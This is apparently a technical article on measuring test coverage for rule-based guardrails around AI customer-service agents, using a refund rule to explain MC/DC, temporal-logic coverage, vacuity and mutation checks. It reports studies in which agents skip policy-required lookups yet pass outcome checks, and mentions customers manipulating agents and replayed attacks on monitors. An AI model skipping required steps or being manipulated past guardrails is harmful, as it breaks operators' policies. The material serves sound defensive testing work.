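To show that the **amount (A)** matters, M must be false, because the amount makes no difference once a manager has approved the refund. V must be true, because the guardrail denies an unverified customer's refund whatever the amount. That leaves 101 (deny) and 001 (allow).

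**Approval (M)** matters only for a large refund to a verified customer, so A and V must both be true. The pair is 101 (deny) and 111 (allow).

A pair of tests can show that **V, the identity check,** matters only if the approval rule doesn't already deny the refund, so "A and not M" must be false. Three pairs qualify: 001 and 000, 011 and 010, and 111 and 110. The first pair needs only one new test, 000 (deny), because 001 is already in the suite.

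| Test | Example | Expected decision | Shows the effect of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | $350, no approval, verified | deny | A, M |
| 001 | $50, no approval, verified | allow | A, V |
| 111 | $350, approved, verified | allow | M |
| 000 | $50, no approval, not verified | deny | V |

Giving each constraint one blocked and one allowed case produced these same four tests. MC/DC adds the comparison between 101 and 001, which shows that the amount matters too.

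For a single rule, a team can report MC/DC as the share of conditions that have a demonstrating pair. The four tests score three out of three. The eighty tests from the opening example, all small refunds with no approval, score one out of three, because they show only that the identity check matters.

The suite reaches 100% MC/DC with either 000 or 110, but each choice misses a different fault. With 000, the suite misses a guardrail that skips the identity check whenever a manager has approved the refund. Using 110 instead catches that fault but misses a guardrail that checks identity only for large refunds. A team that can run a fifth test should include both cases.

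Like the truth table, MC/DC does not require a test at the exact limit. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing any numerical comparison with values just below, exactly at and just above the limit. For the shop, that means refunds of $199.99, $200 and $200.01.

### How many tests MC/DC needs

Every condition can be true or false, so n conditions have 2ⁿ combinations. Unique-cause MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, and a small drawing shows why. Draw a dot for each test, and a line between the two tests that demonstrate each condition. There are n lines, and each one changes a different condition. The lines can't form a closed loop, because going round it would change a condition without ever changing it back. Any drawing of n lines with no loops has at least n + 1 dots. For the refund rule, the drawing is a chain of four dots:

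111 – 101 – 001 – 000

The lines change M, then A, then V.

The reduction in tests is small for a rule with three conditions and very large for long rules. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a decision with 36 inputs, tested at 100 cases per second. Trying every combination would take nearly 22 years, while running 37 tests would take less than half a second. Such decisions are rare, though. In the software of five airborne systems, about 81% of the more than 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, and only two had 36 or more.

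Most guardrail rules are probably short too. A tester who can call the guardrail directly should run all eight refund cases, and NASA also accepts the full set. MC/DC is more useful when a rule has ten conditions, or when each test requires a complete conversation with an agent.

MC/DC also remains practical for large policies. For a policy with 1,280 rules, Xu and colleagues generated 1,280 tests for rule coverage and 3,929 for MC/DC, or about three per rule. The MC/DC tests detected far more planted faults in their experiments, although Xu and colleagues reported in 2022 that these tests caught only half the faults in some policies.

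Aviation developers viewed the cost less favourably. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite a 1999 industry survey in which more than 75% of respondents called the requirement difficult to meet and about 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Those respondents had to cover every decision in an aircraft program, a much larger job than covering the rules of one guardrail.

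### Conditions that cannot change alone

The unique-cause form fails when a condition appears twice. Suppose the shop denies a refund if it is over $200 and unapproved, or if it is over $200 and the account is new. DO-178B counts each appearance of "over $200" as a separate condition, but no test can make one true and the other false.

The "masking" form of MC/DC solves this by letting other conditions change between the two tests, provided that the rule's logic prevents them from affecting the result. For an account that isn't new, the second part of the rule is false at any amount, so if an unapproved refund on such an account rises from $50 to $350 and the decision changes, the first part must be responsible. The tester has to analyse the rule to establish this, which isn't necessary with a unique-cause pair. In February 2001, a group of aviation certification authorities agreed that masking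 should be acceptable for level A software, according to a paper that Hayhurst and colleagues reprint.

Masking can also need fewer than n + 1 tests. For the decision "(p or q) and (r or s)", the four tests 0001, 0100, 0101 and 1010 show that all four conditions matter, where the digits are the values of p, q, r and s in that order. Tests 0001 and 1010 show this for p. Both r and s change between them, but "r or s" stays true, so only p can explain why the decision changes. NASA gives the number of tests for masking as about twice the square root of n, so 16 conditions need about 8 tests instead of 17. Masking needs fewer tests only when the decision mixes "and" with "or" in a suitable way. If every condition is joined by "and", the two forms are identical and both need n + 1 tests.

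### Splitting a decision to need fewer tests

A common objection is that programmers can lower the MC/DC burden without changing what a program does. The refund rule can be written as two shorter decisions:

`needs_approval = amount > 200 and not approved`

`deny = needs_approval or not verified`

The three tests 101, 001 and 110 now give MC/DC for each line separately. For the first line, they cover a large refund without approval, a small one without approval, and a large one with approval. For the second, they cover a refund that needs approval, one that doesn't, and one that doesn't but comes from an unverified customer.

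The missing test is 111, a large approved refund to a verified customer. Without it, a guardrail that ignores manager approval would pass the tests and then refuse every large refund. In 110, the manager's approval changes the first line but not the final decision, because the missing identity check leads to a denial anyway.

The usual reply is to measure the rule as a whole, even if the programmer has split it into parts. Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge that achieving MC/DC for each part does not always achieve it for the whole. To check a test suite, they trace each test through the logic and do not count it for any operation whose result never reaches an observable output. If the final "allow" or "deny" is the only observable output, 110 does not count as evidence about approval, and the tester has to add 111. Writing tests from the policy also helps, because someone who reads R3's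 exception for approved refunds would naturally test one.

NASA advises engineers to avoid requirements with many conditions where they can, because simpler ones are easier to understand and test. The shop can keep the long rule split into two lines as long as it calculates MC/DC on the final decision.

### Policies in Rego and Cedar

Developers of agent guardrails often write rules in Cedar or in Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent. Both languages encourage splitting a rule into parts, so the refund rule would typically become two denials, one for missing approval and one for missing identity. The advice to measure the final decision therefore applies from the start.

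Open Policy Agent's test command can report which lines of a Rego policy ran, which helps find rules that no test reached. Like line coverage in general, though, it doesn't show whether the tests covered every outcome. For example, the cases 101 and 000 would run every line of the two denials without showing that the guardrail ever allows a refund.

With each decision, Cedar returns the rules that determined it. A team can log these during testing and calculate rule coverage in the stricter sense. In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it, whatever their order, so P1 could not have let the $350 refund through. Error tests are still important because Cedar skips any rule it cannot evaluate. If the "verified" field is missing from a request, Cedar may skip the rule that forbids unverified refunds, and a broader rule may then permit the payment. Checking policies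 and requests against a schema, which lists the fields each request must contain, prevents many such errors.

To find out whether each condition has changed the outcome, the team has to record the value of every condition in every test and look for the pairs of tests that show this. A list of executed lines or deciding rules is not enough. The shop can do this for the refund rule by sending four requests straight to the engine, without running the language model. It would still need some tests of the whole agent to confirm that real refund calls reach the engine with the correct amount, approval record and identity status.

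### When a model judges the condition

Suppose the shop adds a fourth condition, S, which is true when a classifier flags the customer's message as an attempt to manipulate the agent. The rule becomes deny = (A and not M) or not V or S. In theory, MC/DC needs only one more test. The four existing tests stay the same, with S false, and a small refund to a verified customer with S true completes the pair for S.

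The tester can't set S directly; they can only write a message and see how the classifier labels it. Changing the message may also change other conditions. For example, adding "my manager already approved this" to the customer's message may change the output of a second model used to judge whether approval exists. The tester then can't tell which condition changed the decision.

Even a clean pair proves little about S, because the classifier may label a rewording of either message differently. Some model judges even give different answers to the same message. The figure of n + 1 tests depends on the tester being able to set each condition to either of two values, and a tester can't set a model's judgement of free text this way.

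The shop can still use MC/DC for the part of the rule that is exact. During testing, it replaces the classifier with a stub, which returns whatever the tester specifies. Five tests then show that each of the four conditions can change the decision. If the classifier returns a score and the rule acts on scores above 0.8, the stub should also return values just below, at and just above 0.8.

The rule would reach 100% MC/DC with the stub in place even if the real classifier labelled every message "safe", so the classifier needs its own test on a large sample of messages that people have labelled. This test should measure the rates of missed attacks and wrongly blocked customers separately. The shop should report these rates next to the MC/DC figure and not combine them with it.

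## How can coverage be measured for rules about the order of actions?

In the refund rule's truth table, "identity verified" is true or false, and a tester who calls the guardrail directly can set it by hand. In a live session, its value depends on what happened before the refund. The agent may have verified the customer ten messages ago, tried and failed, or never tried. A rule like this concerns the whole trace, so a test has to be a sequence of events.

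Many rules in customer-service policies depend on earlier events in this way. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, extended their earlier count of airline requirements to the retail and telecom policies of τ²-Bench. All 28 retail requirements and 49 of 50 telecom ones depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup, compared with 29 of 43 for the airline. Some of these requirements also make one action wait for the result of another. For example, a telecom agent may take a payment only after the customer has accepted the payment request. The airline policy has two such requirements, retail has one, and telecom, where the agent works through a troubleshooting manual, has 27.

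Agents often take actions in the wrong order even when they finish the task. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on multi-step tasks with simple arithmetic tools and checked six aspects of each trace, including the choice of tool, its arguments and the order of calls. The overall order of calls was the weakest aspect for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. The checks came from a single reference run for each task, so some of these failures may be reorderings that a real policy would allow.

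### Writing the identity rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about sequences. At each step of a trace, simple statements such as "paid" (the agent pays a refund at this step) are true or false. Temporal operators then combine these statements across steps. Three are enough here:

- **always P**: P is true at this step and every later one
- **eventually P**: P is true at this step or some later one
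- **P until Q**: Q becomes true at some step, and P is true at every step before it

Papers usually write these as G, F and U. With an arrow for "if ... then", the identity rule is

always (paid → verified)

where "verified" becomes true when an identity check succeeds and stays true for the rest of the session.

The alternative "(not paid) until verified" is too strict because "until" requires verification to happen eventually. A session in which a customer asks about opening hours and leaves would break the rule. For such cases, logicians use a "weak until", which also accepts a trace where verification never happens, provided no payment is made. With weak until, the sentence means the same as the "always" version.

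The order of events within a single step also matters. Elkoussy and Perez observed models batching calls they should have made one after another. If the shop's agent sends the identity check and the refund together, "verified" has to be false for that refund, because the check's result has not come back yet.

### Three measures for written requirements

In *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006) proposed measuring coverage on requirements written in LTL, without looking at the code, because code coverage cannot reveal missing functions.

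Requirements coverage is one of three measures that have been compared. It needs, for each requirement, one test in which the requirement holds. Suppose a rule says that an agent must check a customer's identity before giving a refund. A test in which the customer says hello and leaves gives this rule 100% requirements coverage, because the rule holds when there is no refund.

**Antecedent coverage** applies to requirements of the form "always (P → Q)". The antecedent is P, the "if" part. A test covers the requirement if its trace satisfies

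always (P → Q) and eventually P

and the measure for a whole specification is

antecedent coverage = "if P then Q" requirements for which some test made P true ÷ all "if P then Q" requirements

The greeting no longer counts for the identity rule, but a session in which a verified customer receives $50 does.

**Unique first cause (UFC) coverage** extends MC/DC from single decisions to traces. A condition is the unique first cause of a requirement if it satisfies the requirement in the first state of the trace where the requirement is satisfied. Suppose a customer is owed a refund and the requirement is "eventually (paid or handed to a person)". If the agent pays at step 3 and hands the case over at step 6, "paid" is the unique first cause.

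A test suite achieves UFC coverage if every condition has been both true and false, and the tests show that each condition independently affects the requirement's outcome. Whalen and colleagues mainly use the "positive" obligations, which describe the different ways a requirement can hold, because a correct system should never produce a trace that violates the requirement.

### Deriving the UFC obligations

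For a requirement of the form "always R", each positive obligation has the same structure. R must hold at every step of the trace, and at one or more steps a particular condition must be the only thing that makes R true. In symbols, where r describes such a step, the trace must satisfy

R until (r and always R)

For the identity rule, R is "paid → verified", which is equivalent to "(not paid) or verified". One side of an "or" is solely responsible for the result when the other side is false. That gives two obligations:

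| Condition | What must be true at some step | A trace that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| paid | not paid, and not verified | The customer says hello |
| verified | paid, and verified | The identity check succeeds; the agent pays $50 |

The rule holds at the greeting only because the agent makes no payment, and at the $50 payment only because of the earlier identity check. If the second trace starts with a greeting, it meets both obligations, so one ordinary session gives 100% UFC coverage.

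The stricter "until" version would be even easier to cover. A trace with a greeting followed by a successful identity check, and no refund, meets both of its obligations. A mistake in translating the policy can therefore produce a high coverage figure as well as a wrong rule.

### A test on aircraft software

Whalen and colleagues tried the measures on the flight guidance system of an aircraft, which compares the aircraft's position, speed and altitude with the desired values and generates steering commands. They had 293 requirements in LTL and a formal model of the part that selects the system's operating modes. A model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviours, generated a test for each obligation that any behaviour could meet. They then ran each test suite on the model:

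| | Requirements coverage | Antecedent coverage | UFC coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | 293 | 293 | 887 |
| Tests generated | 293 | 293 | 715 |
| Transitions of the model exercised | 32% | 90% | 99% |
| MC/DC of the model | 0.3% | 24% | 54% |

The first suite did badly because the model checker usually satisfied a requirement in the easiest way, by leaving its "if" part false. Requiring the "if" part to be true made a large difference without adding any tests. The other 172 UFC obligations had no test because the condition each one targeted never affected the requirement in that model. These cases revealed several weaknesses in the requirements.

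Even the UFC suite reached only 54% MC/DC, partly because many requirements referred to a named condition, such as "independent mode", whose definition contained several further conditions. The tests had to make the named condition true but did not have to try each way of doing so. The condition "verified" in the shop's identity rule has the same weakness. If the shop accepts either a code sent by email or a passport check, one test with an email code covers "verified" and leaves the passport check untested. Whalen and colleagues recommend writing requirements in terms of the system's inputs, or adding requirements that define the named condition. For the shop, this means a separate rule that defines verification, with its own tests.

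### Attempted and executed refunds

The identity rule above has a more serious problem when the system under test is a guardrail, because it mentions only refunds that the agent paid. Suppose an unverified customer persuades the agent to propose a $50 refund and the guardrail blocks it. This is the most informative test of the guardrail. But "paid" and "verified" are both false at that step, as they were when the customer said hello, so the two steps leave the same evidence.

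Conversely, the greeting and the verified $50 refund give 100% UFC coverage, but both traces would look the same if someone deleted the guardrail.

The remedy is to record each attempt, the guardrail's decision and the result as separate events, and to write a rule about the attempt:

always ((attempted and not verified) → blocked)

Here "attempted" means that the agent proposes a refund call, whether or not the harness runs it. The "if" part is now the dangerous situation, so antecedent coverage requires a test in which the agent proposes a refund for an unverified customer. UFC coverage requires three things. The rule is equivalent to "(not attempted) or verified or blocked", and each of the three parts must be the only true one at some step:

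| Condition | What must be true at some step | A trace that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| attempted | not attempted, not verified, not blocked | The customer says hello |
| verified | attempted, verified, not blocked | The identity check succeeds; the agent proposes $50; the guardrail allows it |
| blocked | attempted, not verified, blocked | The agent proposes $50; the guardrail blocks it |

The two earlier traces now cover two of the three obligations, or 67%, and the missing obligation is the one that tests the guardrail. A guardrail that refuses every refund can't reach full coverage either, because none of its traces would contain an allowed refund for a verified customer.

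The amount in the last trace is small so that only the identity rule can block the call. Logging which rule caused each block is a further precaution.

Recording attempts should not be difficult, since a guardrail that enforces order has to examine them anyway. AGENT-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), checks before running each proposed call whether the trace would still comply with that call added. The developer only has to keep rejected calls in the log. Old logs may be less helpful. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded attacks through monitors of this kind and concludes that rules about history cannot be enforced properly unless the benchmark records the necessary events and their origins.

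Getting an agent to attempt a forbidden action can be harder than recording the attempt. A careful agent asks for identification before issuing a refund, so even hundreds of conversations may not produce an unverified refund call. The tester can instead replace the model with a script that proposes the call, which tests the guardrail and the harness. Conversations with the real model then show how often the agent attempts such a call on its own.

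### Duties that come later, and sessions that end early

Some rules look forward. The shop might require the agent to send a confirmation after each refund:

always (paid → eventually confirmed)

A guardrail can't enforce this rule by examining the refund call, because the confirmation comes afterwards. Elkoussy and Perez's system checks proposed calls against the trace so far, but it postpones checking rules like this one until the run has ended. The telecom policy has a similar rule that requires the agent to check that a bill's status has changed to "paid" after taking the payment.

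Sessions can end before the agent finishes. Customers close the chat window, connections fail and harnesses stop agents that use too many steps. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's settings, the harness ends a run after repeated violations of the same constraint. LTL normally describes infinite traces, so a tester has to decide what "eventually" means when the trace stops.

Whalen and colleagues discuss three conventions for judging finite traces. Suppose the agent pays a refund and the connection fails before it can send the confirmation. The trace breaks the rule under the "neutral" convention because it contains no confirmation, but not under the "weak" convention, because the agent could still have sent one. Under the "strong" convention, a trace satisfies a rule only if no continuation could break the rule, so no finite trace can satisfy an "always" rule, and the convention is useless for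 testing the identity rule.

For coverage they combine the neutral and weak conventions. A trace has to meet the neutral standard up to the point where it demonstrates a condition's effect, and only the weak standard after that. Consider a session with these events:

1. The agent pays $50.
2. The agent sends a confirmation.
3. The agent pays $30.
4. The connection fails.

If the neutral convention is used throughout, this session earns no credit, because the $30 refund has no confirmation. With the combined convention, it counts as a test of the confirmation duty, because steps 1 and 2 show the agent carrying out that duty. The combined convention seems better for agents, because otherwise one dropped connection would erase the evidence from everything earlier in a long session.

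Coverage credit is separate from the session's verdict. The $30 refund still lacks a confirmation, so the team should report it as unresolved. If many sessions end this way, the agent may be leaving the confirmation too late.

The identity rule avoids these difficulties. Nothing can repair an unverified refund once it has gone through, and a session cut off without such a refund complied for as long as it lasted. A finite trace can also break any of the 293 flight guidance requirements, and none of them used "eventually" or "until", so the original and adapted obligations produced the same tests.

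### An objection to unique first cause

In *A Formal Analysis of Requirements-Based Testing*, Pecheur, Raimondi and Brat (2009) argue that UFC is "too generous" because it counts a condition as covered even when the trace would have satisfied the requirement without it. For the requirement "eventually (paid or handed to a person)", a trace in which the agent pays and then hands the case over covers "paid" under UFC because the payment came first. But the handover would have satisfied the requirement without the payment, so the trace does not show that the payment mattered.

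Under their alternative, called FLIP, a trace that satisfies the requirement adequately tests a condition if changing only that condition's value, at one or more steps, can break the requirement. The payment followed by a handover doesn't adequately test either condition. A session with only a payment adequately tests "paid", and one with only a handover adequately tests "handed to a person".

This definition is closer to the original idea of MC/DC, and it requires no extra sessions here, since UFC also needs two to cover both conditions. The two definitions give the same obligations for "always" rules whose contents refer to a single step, such as the identity rule, so a team whose rules are mostly of that kind can use either. FLIP is safer for duties with several acceptable outcomes.

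### Successful tasks with missing steps

Outcome checks compare the final state of a database with the correct one, so they don't show whether the agent did things in the right order. Kang and colleagues measured how much these checks miss. They define a near miss as a state-changing call in a successful task that the agent made without first doing a lookup the policy requires. For example, an agent might cancel a booking without checking that the fare allows it. If the fare happens to allow it, the final database is still correct.

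Their measure is

call-level near-miss rate = executed state-changing calls that lack a required earlier lookup ÷ all executed state-changing calls

counted only in successful runs of tasks that called for a permitted change. A fixed set of generated guard programs determines which lookups each call needs. The results below are for GPT-5.4 with no guardrail, with the same researchers' earlier guardrail PolicyGuard, and with PolicyGuide, which tracks the agent's position in a workflow and tells it the next required step.

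| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 25.4% | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| PolicyGuard | 32.5% | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| PolicyGuide | 15.6% | 34.7% | 0.0% |

Even with PolicyGuide, 59 of 170 retail calls lacked a required lookup in runs the benchmark marked as successful. The comparison between systems is less certain than the general finding, because each system succeeded on a different set of runs.

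The telecom guard programs could check only for certain lookups, and every system made them, so the telecom zeros do not mean that the agents followed the policy. The programs couldn't check what the customer had agreed to or the order of steps on the customer's own phone, such as switching off airplane mode before testing the connection. Kang and colleagues describe the zeros as a ceiling effect.

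They therefore did a second audit for telecom. Two of the researchers independently wrote down the steps and order that the policy requires for each type of task, then resolved their disagreements. In 160 runs, the agent without a guardrail reached the correct outcome 79 times but followed every applicable step in the right order in only 28 of those. The figures were 88 and 21 with PolicyGuard, and 142 and 90 with PolicyGuide. An outcome check alone would have accepted 51 faulty runs of the unguarded agent. The researchers were judging their own system, and an outside audit might place some steps differently, but a few debatable rules are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

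A near-miss rate measures failure, not coverage. It also excludes blocked calls by definition, so it cannot show whether anyone has tested the guardrail. The shop would need to know both how often executed refunds lacked an identity check and whether its tests included an attempt that the guardrail had to stop.

### Too many histories to count

The obligations so far concern one or two events. Testers can't count every possible history as an obligation because the number of histories grows too fast. If an agent can choose among ten tools at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 calls, even ignoring their arguments. Kaptein and colleagues report seeing agents take thousands of steps on a task.

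Most of these differences are irrelevant to any particular rule. The identity rule gives the same result whether a session has three product searches before the identity check or thirty. Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose that a guardrail keep a short summary of the session and update it after each step. The summary might record whether a person has given approval, the most sensitive data the agent has read and the number of steps so far. They argue that the summary is enough for the eight example policies in their paper, because each policy gives the same answer from it as from the full history. The paper reports no experiments, but the argument is easy to check for simple rules.

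A summary also makes counting possible. Earlier, neither of two $150 payments on one order triggered the approval rule. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) is about failures of this kind, in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. The shop can catch this one by storing the total already refunded on each order and changing condition A to "this refund would bring the order's total above $200". The truth table still has eight rows, however long the session is, and the second $150 payment now falls in row 3, where the guardrail should deny it.

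The summary itself needs tests as well. A guardrail that makes the right decision in all eight rows will still pay the wrong person if something sets "verified" by mistake. For the refund rule, the team could add six obligations about updates:

- a successful identity check sets "verified" to true
- a failed check leaves it false
- switching to another customer's account sets it back to false
- a completed refund adds its amount to the order's total
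- a blocked refund adds nothing
- a refund that the payment service rejects adds nothing

Together with the eight rows, this gives 14 obligations. Each update test should end with a refund attempt, so that a wrong value leads to a wrong decision the tester can see. For instance, after a failed identity check, the agent proposes a $50 refund, which the guardrail should block.

If several agents can issue refunds, they have to share a running total for each order. Otherwise two agents could each refund $150 on the same order, and each agent's own trace would look correct. Kaptein and colleagues include a shared record for this reason, and testing it requires at least two agents or two sessions.

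Counting by summary assumes that nothing outside the summary affects the program's behavior. A harness might delete old messages when a conversation gets too long, including the record of the identity check. A short test would cover the row for a verified customer without revealing this fault. The shop should therefore repeat some of the 14 cases at the end of very long sessions and after interruptions such as a restart, even though this will not change the coverage figure.

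## Would the tests notice a rule that does nothing or is wrong?

A test suite can exercise every obligation on its list and still miss a broken guardrail. The rule under test may not have affected the result, or the test may accept any result. To detect these problems, engineers deliberately change part of what is being checked and see whether the verdict changes. In formal verification, they change requirements or hardware models, while testers change policies or programs.

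### Passing because nothing happened

Model checking is an automatic way to prove that a system meets a requirement. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. For the refund guardrail, a state could record whether the customer is verified, whether a manager has approved the refund and whether the agent is attempting one. The engineer then writes the requirement in temporal logic, and a model checker examines every reachable state. If some sequence of steps breaks the requirement, the model checker prints it as a counterexample; otherwise, it reports success. In 2001, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi noted in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* that most tools stopped there, even though a mistake in the model or the requirement might have caused the success.

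One of their examples is a requirement that every request eventually leads to a grant. A system in which nobody ever makes a request satisfies it. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. The shop's identity rule,

always ((attempted and not verified) → blocked)

passes vacuously if the agent never attempts a refund for an unverified customer. Antecedent coverage would reveal this case, but other parts of a rule can be idle too. The general definition therefore uses replacement. Let φ be the requirement, ψ a part of it, and M a system that satisfies φ:

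ψ does not affect φ in M if M still satisfies φ whatever formula replaces ψ

The requirement passes vacuously if at least one of its parts doesn't affect it. When a part occurs only once, the engineer doesn't have to try every replacement. It is enough to substitute "true" or "false", whichever makes the requirement harder to satisfy. The identity rule needs three substitutions:

| Part | Replaced with | The rule becomes | It still passes if |
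|---|---|---|---|
| blocked | false | the agent never attempts a refund for an unverified customer | nothing challenged the guardrail |
| verified | false | the guardrail blocks every attempted refund | the guardrail refused everything, or the agent attempted nothing |
| attempted | true | at every step, the customer is verified or the guardrail blocks a call | no step had an unverified customer and no block |

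A tester can make the same substitutions on recorded traces without a model checker. If a substitution makes the rule fail, the step where it fails is one that unique first cause (UFC) coverage requires. For example, if the tester replaces "blocked", the rule fails at the step where the guardrail blocked an attempted refund for an unverified customer. A suite with full UFC coverage of this rule therefore can't pass it vacuously.

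In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi call a property vacuous if an engineer could strengthen it without making it fail. They say such properties often signal a problem in the model, its environment or the property itself. The shop could have all three problems. The log might omit rejected calls, the simulated customers might always hand over their email codes, or the rule might still refer to a "refund" tool that someone has renamed "issue_refund".

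In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed trivially in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. One group's experience with hardware is weak evidence of the rate for guardrails, but checking for trivial passes takes so little effort that it would be worthwhile even if the rate were much lower.

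A current Certora tool for verifying blockchain programs uses a simple vacuity check. It adds the line `assert false` to each rule, and if the rule still passes, no execution reached that line. The tool's documentation gives an example in which a starting assumption calls a function that always fails. This leaves no possible starting state, so every claim about what happens next passes. The documentation calls the check useful but warns that it is not a good measure of coverage.

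The same trick works in an ordinary test. Suppose a test loops through the logged calls to "refund" and confirms that each customer was verified. If the tool's name changes, the loop finds no calls and the test passes. A tester can detect this by adding a line that always fails to the body of the loop. If the test still passes, the loop never ran.

### When the agent refuses first

Suppose the shop runs 500 conversations in which simulated customers try to get a refund without proving their identity. The agent declines every time, so the guardrail never receives a forbidden call. The results are encouraging about the agent, but they don't show whether the guardrail would block such a call.

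The team can see the problem if it reports three counts for each rule: conversations aimed at it, forbidden calls the agent proposed, and calls the guardrail blocked. Here the counts are 500, 0 and 0.

These counts can change even if nobody edits the tests. A newer model that breaks fewer rules, as GPT-5 did in Hong and colleagues' experiment, probably also proposes fewer forbidden calls. After an upgrade, a suite that regularly tested the guardrail may therefore stop doing so, while its pass rate stays at 100%.

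A script that constructs the calls, like the one suggested earlier for the identity rule, avoids this dependence on the model. Each test has five steps:

1. Create the session's records, such as a failed identity check and no manager's approval.
2. Write the call that the model might propose, with an exact customer, order and amount.
3. Send it through the same entry point that handles the model's own calls.
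4. Check that the guardrail denied the call for the expected reason and that the payment service received nothing.
5. Change one record so that the policy permits the call, send it again, and check that the payment goes through.

The test needs to use the normal entry point because calling the rule's code directly would miss a tool that never runs the rule, as happened with the bank's loan and brokerage services. The permitted call at the end protects against another kind of vacuous pass. If the tester mistyped the order number, the harness would reject the forbidden call because of the typo, and the test would appear to show that the identity rule works. The permitted call would also fail, revealing the mistake.

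Constructed calls can also contain values that a model would rarely produce, such as a negative amount, the text "350" instead of a number, or an approval number from another order. The guardrail should handle these correctly because a customer might manipulate the agent into sending one.

### Changing the system instead of the rule

In *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues count a part of a system as covered if the success of the verification depends on it. They don't use the definition from ordinary testing, where a part is uncovered if no test reached it, because a model checker visits every state. To check a part, the engineer changes it and runs the model checker again. The part is covered if the specification now fails, and uncovered if it still passes, because the part could then be wrong without anyone noticing.

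In the simplest version, the engineer flips the value of one output in one state. The refund guardrail has one output, the decision, and eight states, which are the rows of its truth table. Suppose the specification consists of R2, which forbids refunds to unverified customers, and R3, which forbids large refunds without approval. Allowing the refund in row 2, 4, 6 or 8 would violate R2, and allowing it in row 3 would violate R3. But the guardrail should allow the refunds in rows 1, 5 and 7, and denying any of them would violate neither rule. The specification therefore detects five of the eight changes, so coverage is 62.5%.

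The uncovered rows point to a gap in the specification. R2 and R3 only forbid things, so a guardrail that denies every refund satisfies both. The shop can add a rule that the guardrail must allow a refund to a verified customer if the amount is at most $200 or a manager has approved it. With this addition, flipping any of the eight decisions breaks a rule, so coverage is 100%.

This can find a rule that the policy's author forgot, which splitting the written policy cannot do, but it works only for behaviour the system already has. For example, if the guardrail keeps no record of past refunds, the engineer has nothing to flip that would reveal the missing rule against refunding an order twice.

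Chockler and colleagues say low coverage may mean that the specification is incomplete, as it was here, or that the system contains something redundant. They also suggest giving engineers the list of uncovered parts as well as a percentage, since the list is the useful result.

They add that engineers should change only what the system controls. The guardrail doesn't decide how much a customer asks for or whether a manager approves, so a tester would learn nothing about the specification by flipping those inputs. With agents, what counts as the system depends on what is being tested. The model's proposed call is an input when testing the guardrail alone, but it is part of the system's own behaviour when testing the whole agent, so a tester can then reasonably ask whether any rule would fail if the call changed.

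A session can also return to the same state several times. If the guardrail blocks an unverified refund, the agent may try again. Chockler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- **structure coverage** flips the output on every visit to the state
- **node coverage** flips it on a single visit
- **tree coverage** flips it on some set of visits

The choice affects which parts count as covered. Suppose the agent confirms a refund at every step after paying, and the rule requires only that a confirmation arrives eventually. Removing one confirmation doesn't break the rule, but removing all of them does. Another rule might require the guardrail to treat identical requests within a session the same way. Flipping one decision breaks that rule, but flipping every decision doesn't.

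The single-visit fault is the easier one to overlook in a guardrail. A guardrail that blocks the first unverified refund but allows an identical retry would pass every test with only one attempt. At least one test of each prohibition should therefore repeat the forbidden call.

### Two checks with the same method

*Sanity checks in formal verification* (Kupferman, 2006) argues that vacuity and coverage are essentially the same kind of check. Both repeat the verification after a small change to see whether the result differs. A vacuity check changes the requirement, and a coverage check changes the system. If the result stays the same, the changed part of the requirement is idle or the changed part of the system is uncovered.

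A technique developed for checking vacuity can often be used for checking coverage, and vice versa. For example, the distinction between changing a value always, once or several times applies to parts of a requirement as well as to states. Both checks can also return an example along with the verdict. A vacuity check can return a witness, which is an execution that satisfies the requirement non-vacuously, such as a session in which the guardrail blocks an unverified refund. A coverage check can return a counterexample for each requirement that fails after the change.

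After a vacuous pass, the shop needs to correct the rule or add a test that exercises it, while for an uncovered decision it usually needs to add another rule.

### When one protection hides another

Suppose the guardrail's identity rule and the payment service's own check both block refunds to unverified customers. If an engineer removes either one alone, the other still blocks these refunds. Both protections therefore count as uncovered under the definition above, even though removing both would let the refunds through.

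Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman dealt with this in later work by using a definition of causality from Halpern and Judea Pearl. A part can be a cause of success even if changing it alone makes no difference. It must be possible to change some other parts, with the specification still satisfied, so that the part in question becomes decisive. A part's degree of responsibility depends on how many other changes this takes:

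responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. If the guardrail's rule is the only protection, k is 0 and its responsibility is 1. With the payment service as a backup, k is 1 and each protection has a responsibility of 1/2. A part that can never become decisive has a responsibility of 0. Plain coverage treats this useless part and the two identity checks alike, while responsibility separates them.

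The same thing happens inside the refund rule. In row 4, an unverified customer asks for a large refund without approval, and both R2 and R3 deny it. Each has a responsibility of 1/2 for that denial. A suite that tested only this row would still pass if someone deleted either rule.

To test a protection that has a backup, the tester disables the backup in a test environment, then removes the protection and checks that a test fails. The tester then repeats this with the roles reversed. A low responsibility score is not a reason to remove a protection. A shop that wants two independent identity checks should expect each to score 1/2, and should worry if one scores 1.

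### Coverage for proofs about code

Some companies use deductive verification to prove properties of their code directly. An engineer writes down what a function must guarantee, and a tool constructs a mathematical proof that the code does so. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) applies the coverage idea from model checking to these proofs. Part of the code counts as uncovered if arbitrary code could replace it without making the verification fail.

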